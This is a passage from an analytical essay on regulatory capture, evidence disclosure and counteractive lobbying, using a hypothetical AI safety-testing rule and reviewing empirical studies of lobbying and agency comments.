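Suppose the legislature adopts the light rule when it hears nothing, and developers must spend $2 for every $1 they give the agency to bury a finding of danger. Without a watchdog, the bonus for reporting the finding has to be 35. Now suppose advocates have an even chance of exposing a buried finding, after which the legislature adopts the strict rule anyway. For developers who pay in advance, silence is then worth half as much, or 35, so they can give the agency at most 17.5. If exposure would also cost the officials 10 in lost pay and reputation, they would want 5 to cover the risk, and a bonus of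 12.5 is enough.

Whether advocates act as watchdogs or as another source of bribery depends partly on which rule applies when the agency reports nothing. In this case the lenient rule applies, so advocates have no reason to want a finding hidden. If the strict rule applied instead, advocates would have a reason to suppress findings that favor the developers, and the developers would be the ones checking up on the agency. Giving advocates the right to see the agency's findings would help only when silence leads to the lenient rule.

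A second interest group can also pay for honest reporting. Laffont and Tirole considered a firm with two groups of customers, one of which costs less to serve, where only the firm and its customers know which group is which. The higher-cost customers can pay the firm to say that they are the lower-cost ones. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to set the same price for everyone, which removes the reason to lie. But if the lower-cost customers can also organise, they can pay the firm to tell the truth, and Congress may do better to let them, provided that such payments are not much more wasteful than taxes.

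Officials are unlikely to extort residents when their agency can hide evidence but not falsify it. They could threaten to bury a danger finding unless the residents paid them, but they would lose their bonus if they carried out the threat. Laffont and Tirole thought the threat would be believable only from an agency that could build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

### Evidence that officials can invent

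The assumption that officials can hide evidence but not forge it fits some findings much better than others. A record of a system helping a tester break into a computer is hard to fake. But whatever an inspector finds, she can give the opinion that a system is too risky to release, so a bonus of 35 for reporting danger would give her a reason to report it every time.

Tirole argued in his early work that a supervisor's reports are useless if nobody can verify them. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, add that such a supervisor can practise extortion as well as take bribes, by threatening an innocent worker with a bad report. They found that her reports can still be useful if she starts work before the worker decides how hard to try, and if both earn more when a public measure shows success. She then does better by promising to be fair, since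 a worker who expects extortion won't bother to work.

An inspector who works alongside developers while they build a system would meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet. A safety record is informative about common accidents, but for a rare disaster the public may see no sign of success or failure for many years.

An agency can also avoid learning anything. Laffont and Tirole assumed that the agency's budget determines its chance of discovering the truth. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) let the supervisor accept a payment to stop monitoring, and found that preventing this may require a larger gap between her pay for reporting evidence and her pay for reporting none.

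In the example, suppose the tests have a one in ten chance of revealing danger. Stopping them is worth 7 on average to the developers, who can give the agency up to 3.5 if each $1 it receives costs them $2. A bonus of 35 for finding danger is also worth 3.5 on average, so officials who find testing even slightly troublesome would take the developers' offer. If avoiding that trouble were worth 0.5 to them, the bonus would have to rise to 40 to match the offer.

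### Promises that no court will enforce

A firm that buys an official's silence has to trust her to stay silent, and she may have to trust it to reward her later. As with promises in a menu auction, neither can sue if the other breaks the deal. Angelucci and Russo quote the economist Hideshi Itoh, who conceded that it is extreme to assume such deals always hold, but thought it also extreme "to assume that no promise can be honored". De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, note that people often treat future jobs and direct bribes as interchangeable ways of rewarding lenient regulators. But a future job requires more trust from the official. She can collect a bribe before she hides anything, while a job offer comes after she has given up her bonus, when the firm no longer needs her.

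Laffont and Tirole also treated the agency as one person. If ten engineers know about a dangerous result, the developers have to buy the silence of all ten. If the legislature offers a bonus to whichever engineer reports first, the developers have to give each of them at least that much. When each dollar an engineer receives costs the developers $2, a bonus of 3.5 would use up the whole 70 that silence is worth to them, so it would have the same effect as a bonus of 35 paid to a single official. This suggests that the model exaggerates the danger when many people know about a finding. The danger is more worrying when one senior official decides what goes into the report.

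### A legislature that wants the truth

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress maximises total welfare and uses every tool it has to prevent capture. They called this "clearly an oversimplification", since interest groups influence members of Congress too, but defended it as a first step. They also suggested that "the agency" could stand for a regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, which would both deceive the rest of Congress.

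The defence works less well when groups can influence the whole legislature. If the developers can pay legislators to keep the light rule even after the agency reports a danger, they have no need to bribe the agency, and a bonus for honest reporting achieves nothing. Legislators who prefer not to know about the danger might also cut the testing budget.

A benevolent Congress never gains by limiting its own powers, so the model cannot explain why many laws forbid regulators to use certain tools. In a companion paper subtitled *Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole (1989) argued that such restrictions affect officials' incentives to side with interest groups and how well watchdogs can supervise them. Tirole suggested that fear of abuse also explains why democracies divide power between branches of government and rely on independent judges, the press and advocates for groups that lack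 representation.

The theory is also hard to test. It predicts few bribes, so finding few bribes doesn't count against it. It predicts rigid rules and weak incentives instead, but Tirole himself gives other reasons for those, such as the difficulty of measuring what agencies achieve and the risk that a firm rewarded for cutting costs will also cut quality.

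## Competition in evidence

An agency that cannot investigate everything itself can ask for information from the groups that will gain or lose from its decision. These groups usually know more about the industry than the agency does, and much lobbying consists of giving officials facts and arguments. Every group has a reason to leave out facts that hurt its case, so economists have asked when an agency can still learn the truth from what the groups tell it.

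### Learning from one biased source

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. They found that one biased party may be enough if the regulator is suspicious of whatever that party leaves out.

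Suppose the three developers have tested their systems together and got a danger score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The regulator wants to require $10 million of safety work for each point. The developers want to do as little of this work as possible, and they can show her the score or withhold it. If she hears nothing and assumes an average score, she will require $30 million. Developers with a score of 1 or 2 would do better to show it, so she should conclude from silence that the score is at least 3. The same reasoning then applies to a score of 3, and after that to a score of 4.

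| Scores that silence could mean | Work required after silence | Scores that developers would rather show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $30 million | 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 5 | $40 million | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | $45 million | 4 |
| 5 | $50 million | None |

Economists call this unravelling. In the end only developers with a 5 stay silent, so the regulator can infer a 5 from silence. Vague statements don't help developers either. If they say truthfully that the score is "no higher than 4", she should treat it as a 4, because developers with a lower score would have said so.

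Milgrom and Roberts require the regulator to think strategically, know which way the developers would like to mislead her, and know what they might be hiding. If she has never heard of a danger, she won't notice that nobody mentioned it.

She also has to know whether the developers have run the test. Suppose that half the time they haven't, and she can't tell. Developers with a 4 or 5 can then stay silent and be mistaken for developers who have no results. She would require about $34 million of work from silent developers, which saves those with a 5 about $16 million. If the law required developers to run the test and keep the results, a lack of results would no longer explain their silence.

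When the regulator can choose only between the light and strict rules, the result depends on what everyone expects. With the figures from the discussion of hidden findings, she prefers the light rule if the chance of danger is below one in eight, as it is when one system in ten is dangerous. In that case, if everyone expects silence to lead to the light rule, developers with safe systems have no need to show their results, so silence reveals nothing and she keeps the light rule. If everyone expects silence to lead to the strict rule, those developers show their results, and silence indicates danger. Average total welfare is $40 million under the first expectation and $47 million under the second, so a regulator may gain a lot by announcing in advance that developers must prove their systems safe.

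### What an opponent adds

Many regulators are less suspicious than this. Suppose a regulator believes whatever evidence she sees and assumes a score of 3 if she sees none. The developers will show her a 1 or 2 and hide a 4 or 5. If safety advocates have the same test results, they will show her the 4 or 5. She then learns the true score without thinking about anybody's motives. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can reduce or remove the need for a sophisticated regulator when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

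They found that competition can also do this when the regulator wants to advance the parties' own welfare. Suppose she is about to choose the light rule because she doesn't know that the systems are dangerous. The strict rule would raise total welfare by 70. Any change that raises the total must make somebody better off, and here the residents would gain 140. So somebody always has a reason to bring her the missing evidence.

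This argument fails if some of the people affected have no voice. Suppose a study finds that the light rule prevents few accidents, so that it is worth 10 to the residents instead of 60, and that it keeps a fourth developer out of the market. The protection earns the three developers 30, and they pay 20 for tests. Businesses that buy AI services pay 50 more in higher prices. The rule therefore lowers total welfare by 30. Yet the developers and the residents each gain 10 from it, so neither will publicise the study. The business customers would publicise it if they had a lobby and knew the study existed.

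Milgrom and Roberts concluded that in settings like this a regulator may need both competing interested parties and skepticism about their claims. Opponents may also fail to address each other's evidence. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis by Furnas and co-authors, which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different political parties cited largely different research papers. Only 5 per cent of the papers were cited by both sides.

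### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator

Milgrom and Roberts took the evidence as given, but usually somebody has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explained why a decision maker might hire two partisans to find it instead of one neutral investigator.

Suppose the regulator will keep the light rule unless she gets evidence for changing it. Evidence of hidden danger would justify the strict rule, and evidence that the tests are useless would justify no rule. If she gets both kinds, they cancel out and she keeps the light rule. Each search costs $1 million and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. She can't tell how hard anyone has looked, so she can only pay according to the decision she makes.

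The regulator would have to pay a neutral investigator a bonus when the rule changes, because a bonus for keeping the light rule would reward finding nothing. But once the investigator has found evidence of danger, searching for evidence on the other side can only put the bonus at risk, so the investigator stops. If the investigator had to commit to both searches before seeing any results, the bonus would have to be $12.5 million to make the second search worthwhile, and the regulator would pay $6 million on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would make the second search worthwhile.

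The regulator can solve this problem by hiring two advocates. One earns a bonus only if she adopts the strict rule, and the other only if she drops the rule. Each wins 24 per cent of the time, so a bonus of about $4.2 million covers the cost of a search. The regulator pays $2 million on average, exactly the cost of the two searches. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision. Partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents, because someone who already cares about the outcome needs less pay to look for evidence.

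Each side will hide any evidence it finds that helps the other, so the regulator depends on the other side being able to find it too. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model she can ensure this by setting both sides' bonuses, but she can't set the incentives of lobbies. The developers have a $70 million stake in avoiding the strict rule, and the advocates have whatever share of the residents' stake they have managed to organise.

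### Evidence that money can buy

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, model a contest in which two sides pay to produce evidence for a decision maker who has no control over what they have at stake. They describe a court, but also apply the model to lobbying, advertising and election campaigns. The court updates its opinion using the evidence it sees, without considering who paid for it or what they left out. This is nearly the opposite of how Milgrom and Roberts's suspicious regulator behaves. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend this assumption by citing psychological research on how audiences respond to messages.

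Suppose advocates spend x on showing that the systems are dangerous, and developers spend y on showing that they are safe. In one version of the model, the chance that the regulator adopts the strict rule is

(1 − g) × a × x / [(1 − g) × a × x + g × y]

In this formula, g is how sure the regulator must be that the systems are dangerous, and a is the strength of the advocates' evidence per dollar relative to the developers'. The formula applies when evidence gets stronger in proportion to spending and neither side knows the regulator's starting opinion. Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the truth is easier to support, so a is above 1 if the systems are dangerous and below 1 if they are safe.

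In the testing-rule example, let a be 2 if the systems are dangerous and one half if they are safe. The two sides spend in proportion to their stakes, as in the earlier contest. The strict rule costs the developers 70 more than the light rule. To the residents, it is worth 140 more than the light rule if the systems are dangerous and 60 more if they are safe.

| Systems | Organised share of residents' stake | Chance of strict rule if regulator must be 50% sure | Chance if she must be 75% sure |
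|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | A tenth | 28.6% | 11.8% |
| Dangerous | All | 80% | 57.1% |
| Safe | A tenth | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Safe | All | 30% | 12.5% |

Having the truth on their side helps residents, but not enough to make up for weak organisation. With a tenth of the residents' stake organised, the regulator leaves dangerous systems under the light rule 71 per cent of the time. It makes this mistake more often if it requires stronger proof before acting, even though that looks cautious. Skaperdas and Vaidya acknowledge that a richer party can mislead a court that takes evidence at face value.

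Over longer periods, money can also pay for the institutions that produce arguments. *Investing in Influence* applies the same approach to lobbying and finds that policy moves even further from what the majority wants when lobbies can invest in think tanks, industry associations and policy specialists. The paper's main example of one-sided evidence is the Volcker Rule, the part of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms meant to stop banks from trading on their own account. After Congress passed the law, the agencies heard overwhelmingly from financial institutions. The rule took effect five years later, with many exemptions, and now runs to 430 pages. The banks may have caused much of the delay and complexity, although separating a bank's own trading from its customers' trading would have been complicated anyway.

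Skaperdas and Vaidya also consider a case in which each side finds either convincing evidence or nothing, and spending more raises its chance of finding some. The outcome can then depend on the difference between the two sides' chances. *Difference‐Form Persuasion Contests* finds that in one form of this contest, neither side's best spending depends on what the other spends. In that form, the developers could not scare the advocates off by spending heavily first, although they could in the earlier contest. This would fit Ando's finding that opposing groups did not seem to react to each other over the endangered species list.

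A regulator who notices who is spending can learn from it. Bucovetsky and Glazer (2003), in *How Rent Seeking Can Promote Efficiency*, modelled two firms that want the same favour from a government, which would rather refuse if the favour is worth too much to them. Suppose lobbying costs a firm 10 and the favour is worth either 100 or 40. If the government refuses whenever both firms lobby, each firm lobbies 80 per cent of the time when the favour is worth 100 and 50 per cent of the time when it is worth 40. The government is therefore about two and a half times as likely to see both firms lobbying when the favour is worth 100, and may be right to refuse. A regulator could similarly learn from a fierce campaign against a testing rule, but she could not tell whether the developers expected the tests to be expensive or to find a problem.

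### Who can examine a frontier model

The developers of the most capable AI models control most of the evidence about those models. They hold the training records and internal test results, and they largely decide which outsiders may examine a system before its release. Advocates can test the products on sale, but these may behave differently from the companies' internal versions. In the scoring example, advocates without the test results could not show an unsuspicious regulator that the score was a 4 or a 5, so she would keep assuming it was a 3.

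A suspicious regulator wouldn't need the advocates' evidence if the developers of safe systems could prove that they were safe, but this is often impossible. If a system helps a tester break into a computer network, the test proves that it can, but if the attempt fails, the tester may not have tried hard enough. Developers with a score of 1 then can't prove their score, and unravelling never starts. A regulator who assumes the worst would apply the strict rule to safe and dangerous systems alike, which is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above the same threshold of one in eight.

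Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, suggests a way around part of this problem. Evidence that parties can fake is still useful as long as it costs less to produce for someone who behaved well. Sanchirico argues that evidence nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice for a regulator. A careful developer could hand over test logs and outside reviewers' reports that it already has, while a careless one would have to invent them. Avoiding the strict rule saves the developers 70, so the regulator can rely on such records if faking them would cost more than that. When a rule threatens billions of dollars in revenue, the records would have to cost much more to fake.

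Even with full access, advocates may not be able to afford the evidence. Suppose a study costs $5 million and has a one in ten chance of proving that the systems are dangerous. On average, it would raise total welfare by $7 million and be worth $14 million to the residents. Advocates who represent a tenth of the residents would value it at only $1.4 million, so they wouldn't pay for it. University researchers fill some of the gap because their salaries don't depend on winning a regulatory fight, but they are not fully independent of the industry. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that AI firms fund academic research and control much of the data and computing power that researchers need.

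### What commenters on AI policy cite

In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues measured how much evidence different groups submit to US agencies. They searched the Federal Register, where agencies announce proposed rules, and selected 40 dockets on AI, from 10 agencies, that had led to an official response such as guidance or a report. A docket is an agency's file on one proposal or request for information. The 40 dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers removed duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages, which left the 2,664 already mentioned.

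The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations. To check it, they marked up 101 comments by hand and found 4,813 pieces of citation text. When near matches were counted as correct, the model found between 81 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the type, and about four fifths of what it returned was right. The researchers used simple rules to sort most of the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. Another model, Claude Opus 5, looked up the 2,714 citations that the rules could not place. The researchers kept the 1,355 answers in which it reported high confidence, checked 623 of those by hand and found 620 correct.

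The researchers had more trouble sorting the commenters. In a test sample of 100 organisations, their method assigned the right industry code to 84, although these codes are much finer than the six types of commenter in the analysis. Errors at this rate could blur the differences between groups but probably did not create the large ones. The table compares comments of equal length.

| Type of commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment |
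|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 |
| Universities | 2.4 |

The differences among the last four groups are too small to be reliable. Universities stood out for citing research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so firms may leave the legal arguments to their associations.

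These figures are evidence against one version of capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical literature that nobody else can match. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". But citations usually point to sources that other people can look up, and the developers' main advantage is what they have not published. A company can write "our own tests found no problem" without citing anything. Few citations could therefore mean that a company has little evidence, or that it has a lot that outsiders can't check.

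Because civil society groups cite many kinds of source, Tran and colleagues interpret them as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before a regulator. The data do not establish this, since the study did not record which policies the comments supported. A partisan in Dewatripont and Tirole's model would also cite research, laws and news reports if they all helped the same cause.

The study also found that 38 of the 779 commenters made 55 per cent of all the citations that commenters made to their own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 49 per cent for civil society organisations, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

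A commenter's type may also hide where its money comes from. *How the insiders win* (Bownds, 2021) describes a study by Bertrand and co-authors of corporate donations to American nonprofits. Shortly after a firm gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the firm, and its comments were more similar to the firm's than those of other nonprofits. When a firm's recent grantees had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the firm's comments. Firms may donate to groups that already agree with them, but even then, a regulator who counts the nonprofit as a separate source of support will overestimate how much independent support the firm's position has.

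Tran and colleagues could not measure influence, because many of the dockets had not led to any regulation. They also did not examine what each citation was for. Other researchers have studied whether comments change rules in cases where final rules existed. Tran and colleagues add that the AI industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company that can make its case in a private meeting has less reason to cite its sources in a public comment.

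## Whether opposing lobbies offset each other in practice

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that concentrated private power tends to produce an opposing power on the other side of the market, which he called countervailing power. Large steel companies faced a strong steelworkers' union, and large manufacturers had to sell to chain stores big enough to demand lower prices. Galbraith was writing mainly about buyers and sellers, but the idea also suggests that a strong lobby will sooner or later meet another one. He did not think opposing power would always develop unaided. Farmers and many workers had needed laws that helped them bargain, and he regarded support for such groups as one of the main jobs of modern government.

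Counteractive lobbying is lobbying done to cancel the effect of an opponent's lobbying. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* notes that researchers have used the idea to explain how groups form, why they lobby friendly legislators, and when they lobby federal agencies.

Two lobbies offset each other if the policy ends up where it would have been had neither lobbied. Nobody can observe what the policy would have been without lobbying, so researchers look for indirect signs, such as a group that lobbies only when its opponent does, or a richer side that wins no more often than a poorer one. Both signs can mislead. In the menu auction with everyone organised, the developers far outspent the advocates without changing the policy. In the contest based on Becker's model, two sides with equal stakes have even odds of winning, but the legislature might have been certain to pass the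 rule if neither had lobbied.

### The fight over Robert Bork

In 1987 President Reagan nominated Robert Bork, a conservative judge, to the Supreme Court. *Bork Nomination* describes how groups such as Planned Parenthood, Common Cause and the American Civil Liberties Union immediately campaigned against him with television advertisements, letter-writing and lobbying. The Senate rejected him by 58 votes to 42.

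In 1963 Bauer, Pool and Dexter reported that business lobbyists working on trade policy spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them, which looks like a waste of money. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994), in *Counteractive Lobbying*, suggested that the lobbyists were trying to stop opponents from winning those legislators over. Suppose a senator is inclined to vote for the testing rule. The developers have a reason to lobby her because they might change her mind, but the advocates have no reason to lobby her unless the developers do. Groups should therefore lobby friendly legislators mainly where their opponents are lobbying the same people. Austen-Smith and Wright compared which senators the groups for and against Bork had lobbied in this campaign, and concluded that the pattern fitted this explanation.

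Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech disputed this in 1996, arguing that the concept and the way the test measured it were ambiguous, and that one unusually prominent fight was a poor basis for a general theory. Austen-Smith and Wright defended their argument in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying*, published in the same issue of the journal. It is hard to answer the objection about the choice of case by analysing the same case further. In that fight, almost every organisation with an interest in the Court was already active, and the Senate had to vote yes or no. In most regulatory disputes, groups can stay out, and the two sides can argue about details for years.

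Hall and Deardorff (2006) treated lobbying as a subsidy to allied legislators. Legislators have little time and few staff, so lobbyists supply research, draft text and political intelligence that let their allies do more of what they already wanted to do. On this account, a group gains from lobbying an ally even when nobody is lobbying against it, and a richer group gives its allies more help.

If lobbying mostly answers an opponent's arguments, a small advocacy group might neutralise a large developer by making sure each wavering legislator hears a reply. But if lobbying mostly pays for legislative work, the group would need something like the developer's budget. Ando's study of the endangered species list found little sign that opposing groups reacted to each other, which fits the second account slightly better.

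### Money and outcomes on 98 issues

Baumgartner and Leech later took part in a much broader study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). To avoid choosing famous fights, the researchers drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the more active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed the issues for about four years.

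In the study, a "side" meant everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. Most issues had two sides, one that wanted a change and one that defended existing policy. About 40 per cent of the 2,221 advocates on these sides were government officials, and very few of the important officials were neutral.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that corporations, trade associations and professional associations each spent an average of about $1 million on lobbying, while citizens' groups averaged less than a fifth of that. Yet the side with more resources got what it wanted only 45 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the measure of resources. Among individual groups, the correlation between success and any measure of wealth or staff was below 0.10. Businesses did slightly better than other groups. Sides also did better when they had allies in the middle ranks of government,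 such as the chairs of congressional committees.

One of two explanations Baumgartner and colleagues gave is competition, in which groups commit more resources when an opponent does. In the dispute over permanent normal trade relations with China, the White House, three former presidents, Republican leaders and much of American business worked for the bill. The opponents lost, although they had the Democratic whips in the House on their side, more powerful allies than most lobbyists ever have.

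The other explanation is that rich and poor groups often join forces. When drug companies and AIDS activists lobbied together for money to buy medicines for people without adequate insurance, each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500. Telephone companies paid for the whole campaign against a 3 per cent excise tax, and recruited consumer groups because, a coalition member said, the campaign needed "a human face". Groups on the same side win or lose together, so these alliances weaken any statistical link between a group's wealth and its success.

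This second explanation makes the study less informative about contests between unequal opponents, because a drug company that agrees with patients is not being offset by anyone. The sample is also small. Even if all 98 issues entered the comparison, a richer side that truly won 50 per cent of the time could easily appear to win anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. The result therefore rules out the richer side winning 80 per cent of the time, but not 60 per cent, which Baumgartner and colleagues named as about the least one should see if money buys influence.

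### Business groups and mass-based groups

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied many more policies in less detail. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. They used the answers to estimate the views of people with average incomes and of people at the 90th income percentile, their proxy for economic elites. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries.

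Gilens and Page estimated in one regression how the preferences of affluent people, interest groups and average citizens each related to whether the US government adopted a policy change. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, and the last was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they separated the interest groups, the coefficient was 0.43 for business groups and 0.24 for mass-based groups, such as unions and the retired people's association AARP. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured.

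Those last two figures suggest that mass-based groups have some influence of their own, but less than business. They are weak evidence on whether the groups offset each other. The positions of business and mass-based groups were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.10, so the two often weren't fighting over the same policies. The interest-group measure also compares the number of groups in favour with the number against, and equal numbers give a score of zero. This assumes that opposing groups cancel out instead of testing whether they do.

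Most of the later dispute concerned citizens and elites. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the original regression explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and argued that it could miss real influence by average citizens. In a reply excerpted on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page accepted that some of the criticisms were sensible.

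Comparing majorities treats a 51 to 49 per cent split the same as an 80 to 20 split, so the 53 per cent figure probably understates the advantage of the affluent. Even so, the figure suggests a much smaller advantage than the coefficients seem to imply. Nothing in the exchange overturned the finding that business groups had more influence than mass-based groups, although that finding depends on the same regression.

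### Comments on agency rules

Agencies publish both a proposed rule and a final one, so researchers can see what changed after each side commented. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) covers more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence was also greater when businesses made up a larger proportion of the commenters, as one would expect if opposition offsets some of it.

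In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention to the rule. Presidential attention had no such effect.

More recently, *Hearing, not heeding* (Love, 2026) separated the comments that agencies mention from the ones that change a rule. It found that, in the 854 rules mentioned earlier, issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. As Tran and colleagues summarise the argument, agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, because a court may later ask whether they considered the objections. A long discussion of a company's letter in a final rule may therefore mean that the agency was preparing for that company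 to sue.

The remaining third is harder to interpret. A change that follows a comment may be one the agency already wanted, and a small change in wording can be worth more to a firm than a dozen clarifications. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer language, but to significantly fewer requests for a different policy.

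Studies of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, show why citations and influence should be measured separately. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, the commission cited experts far more often than their effect on final rules would predict. By contrast, *Comments that Count* (2026) found that letters from public companies about corporate governance were more likely both to be cited and to bring about material changes the companies wanted, particularly when the letters supported management.

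In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied individual obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution limit. They examined 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and found 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of them. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the rest. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and might have been due to chance. The overall difference may therefore arise because some rulemakings attract more comments and undergo more revision, rather than because comments lead to revisions.

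Fan and Yao also found that opposition made little difference. The agency revised 62 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68 per cent of those that at least one supported. A simpler explanation than balance between opposing lobbies is that agencies do not decide by tallying comments for and against, which would also explain why mass-comment campaigns seem to achieve so little, though the result could also be a sign of such balance. Devin Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them. Legislators disproportionately supported coalitions led by business, while public interest coalitions ran most of the public pressure campaigns.

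Some direct evidence on what happens when one side is missing comes from the White House's reviews of major rules before agencies issue them. Outside groups can ask to meet the reviewers, and Haeder and Yackee studied those meetings. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, reports that they found more changes to rules where more groups had lobbied. The Center reads the study as showing that industry's arguments were most successful when nobody opposed them. Countervailing power would predict this, but it may also happen because opponents stay away from requests that are harmless or obviously reasonable.

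Advocates may be able to make up for small numbers by choosing their allies well. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* cites Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are more responsive to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Baumgartner and colleagues observed the same kind of alliance in Congress. A safety group that wins over insurers or a professional association may gain more influence than it could by spending its members' money.

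### Fights that never happen

The studies disagree partly because they observe different stages of a dispute. Yackee and Yackee started with published proposals, Baumgartner and colleagues with the issues lobbyists were working on, and Gilens and Page with questions pollsters had chosen to ask. Each starting point leaves out disputes that one side had already won.

Suppose there are 100 possible rules that would cost a rich industry money and help a large, poorly organised public. On 60 of them, the industry is so much stronger that nobody tries to pass them. On the other 40, a patron or a scandal has strengthened the public's side enough to match the industry, and each side wins half. A researcher who studies only the 40 contested rules will find that the industry wins half the time, although it gets its way on 80 of the 100. Baumgartner and colleagues went further than most to include obscure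 issues, but their sample included only issues that at least one lobbyist was working on.

Lobbying can also be one-sided before an agency publishes a proposal. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review, regulated firms dominated the informal meetings with officials and submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments, while the people the rules would protect filed only a few general ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that in Securities and Exchange Commission rulemaking, 15 per cent of companies' responses were accompanied by a meeting with the agency, compared with about 1 per cent of small investors' responses. Firms that had met the agency were about 7 percentage points more likely to see their views reflected in a proposal.

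In the testing-rule example, suppose an agency proposes the strict rule, developers object, and the final rule is the light one. A study that compares the proposed and final rules will count this as a win for business. If the developers had persuaded the agency to propose the light rule from the start, the text would not have changed and the study would have found no influence, even though the developers would have gotten the same rule without a second fight.

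These designs can therefore show that business does better than other groups that take part, or that spending more does not guarantee success, but not what a weak group would achieve with more money, because groups choose where to spend according to their chances. Estimating that would require a change in one side's resources unrelated to the issue, such as a donor's unexpected death or a new limit on contributions. Ujhelyi's figures from Missouri come from such a change, but they cover union and business contributions, not the policies that followed.

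### The advantage of existing policy

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. On most of the issues they studied, little changed over the four years. Officials have limited time, most proposals fail for lack of attention, and defenders often need to do very little until a proposal becomes a serious threat.

The advantage of defending existing policy can hide the effect of money in a simple comparison of win rates. Suppose the defending side wins 70 per cent of the time when both sides are equally rich, and being richer adds 10 points to either side's chances. The richer side then wins 80 per cent of the time when it defends existing policy and 40 per cent when it wants a change. If it wants a change on three issues out of four, it wins half the time overall. Baumgartner and colleagues also modelled defenders and challengers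 separately, which guards against this mistake.

A new American law usually has to pass a committee and a floor vote in both the House and the Senate, and then go to the president. If the law leaves the details to an agency, the fight continues at the agency, in White House review and in the courts. Supporters have to win at nearly every stage, so one loss can be enough to defeat them. If they had a 50 per cent chance at each of three independent bodies, they would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. They would need about a 79 per cent chance at each to have an even chance overall.

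The real disadvantage may be larger, because the number of bodies to persuade also affects how much each side spends. In the earlier contest over the strict rule, each side had $90 million at stake, spent $22.5 million and had an even chance of winning, but they had only one body to persuade.

Now suppose two bodies must approve the rule in turn. If the advocates win at the first, they face the same contest at the second, where on average they gain $45 million and spend $22.5 million. Winning at the first body is therefore worth only $22.5 million to them. The developers would lose $45 million on average at the second body and also spend $22.5 million, so stopping the rule at the first is worth $67.5 million to them. The advocates' chance of winning at the first body falls to 22.5 out of 90, or 25 per cent. The table gives the results, with money in millions of dollars.

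| Bodies that must approve | Advocates spend at the first | Developers spend at the first | Advocates' chance at the first | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.5 | 22.5 | 50% | 50% |
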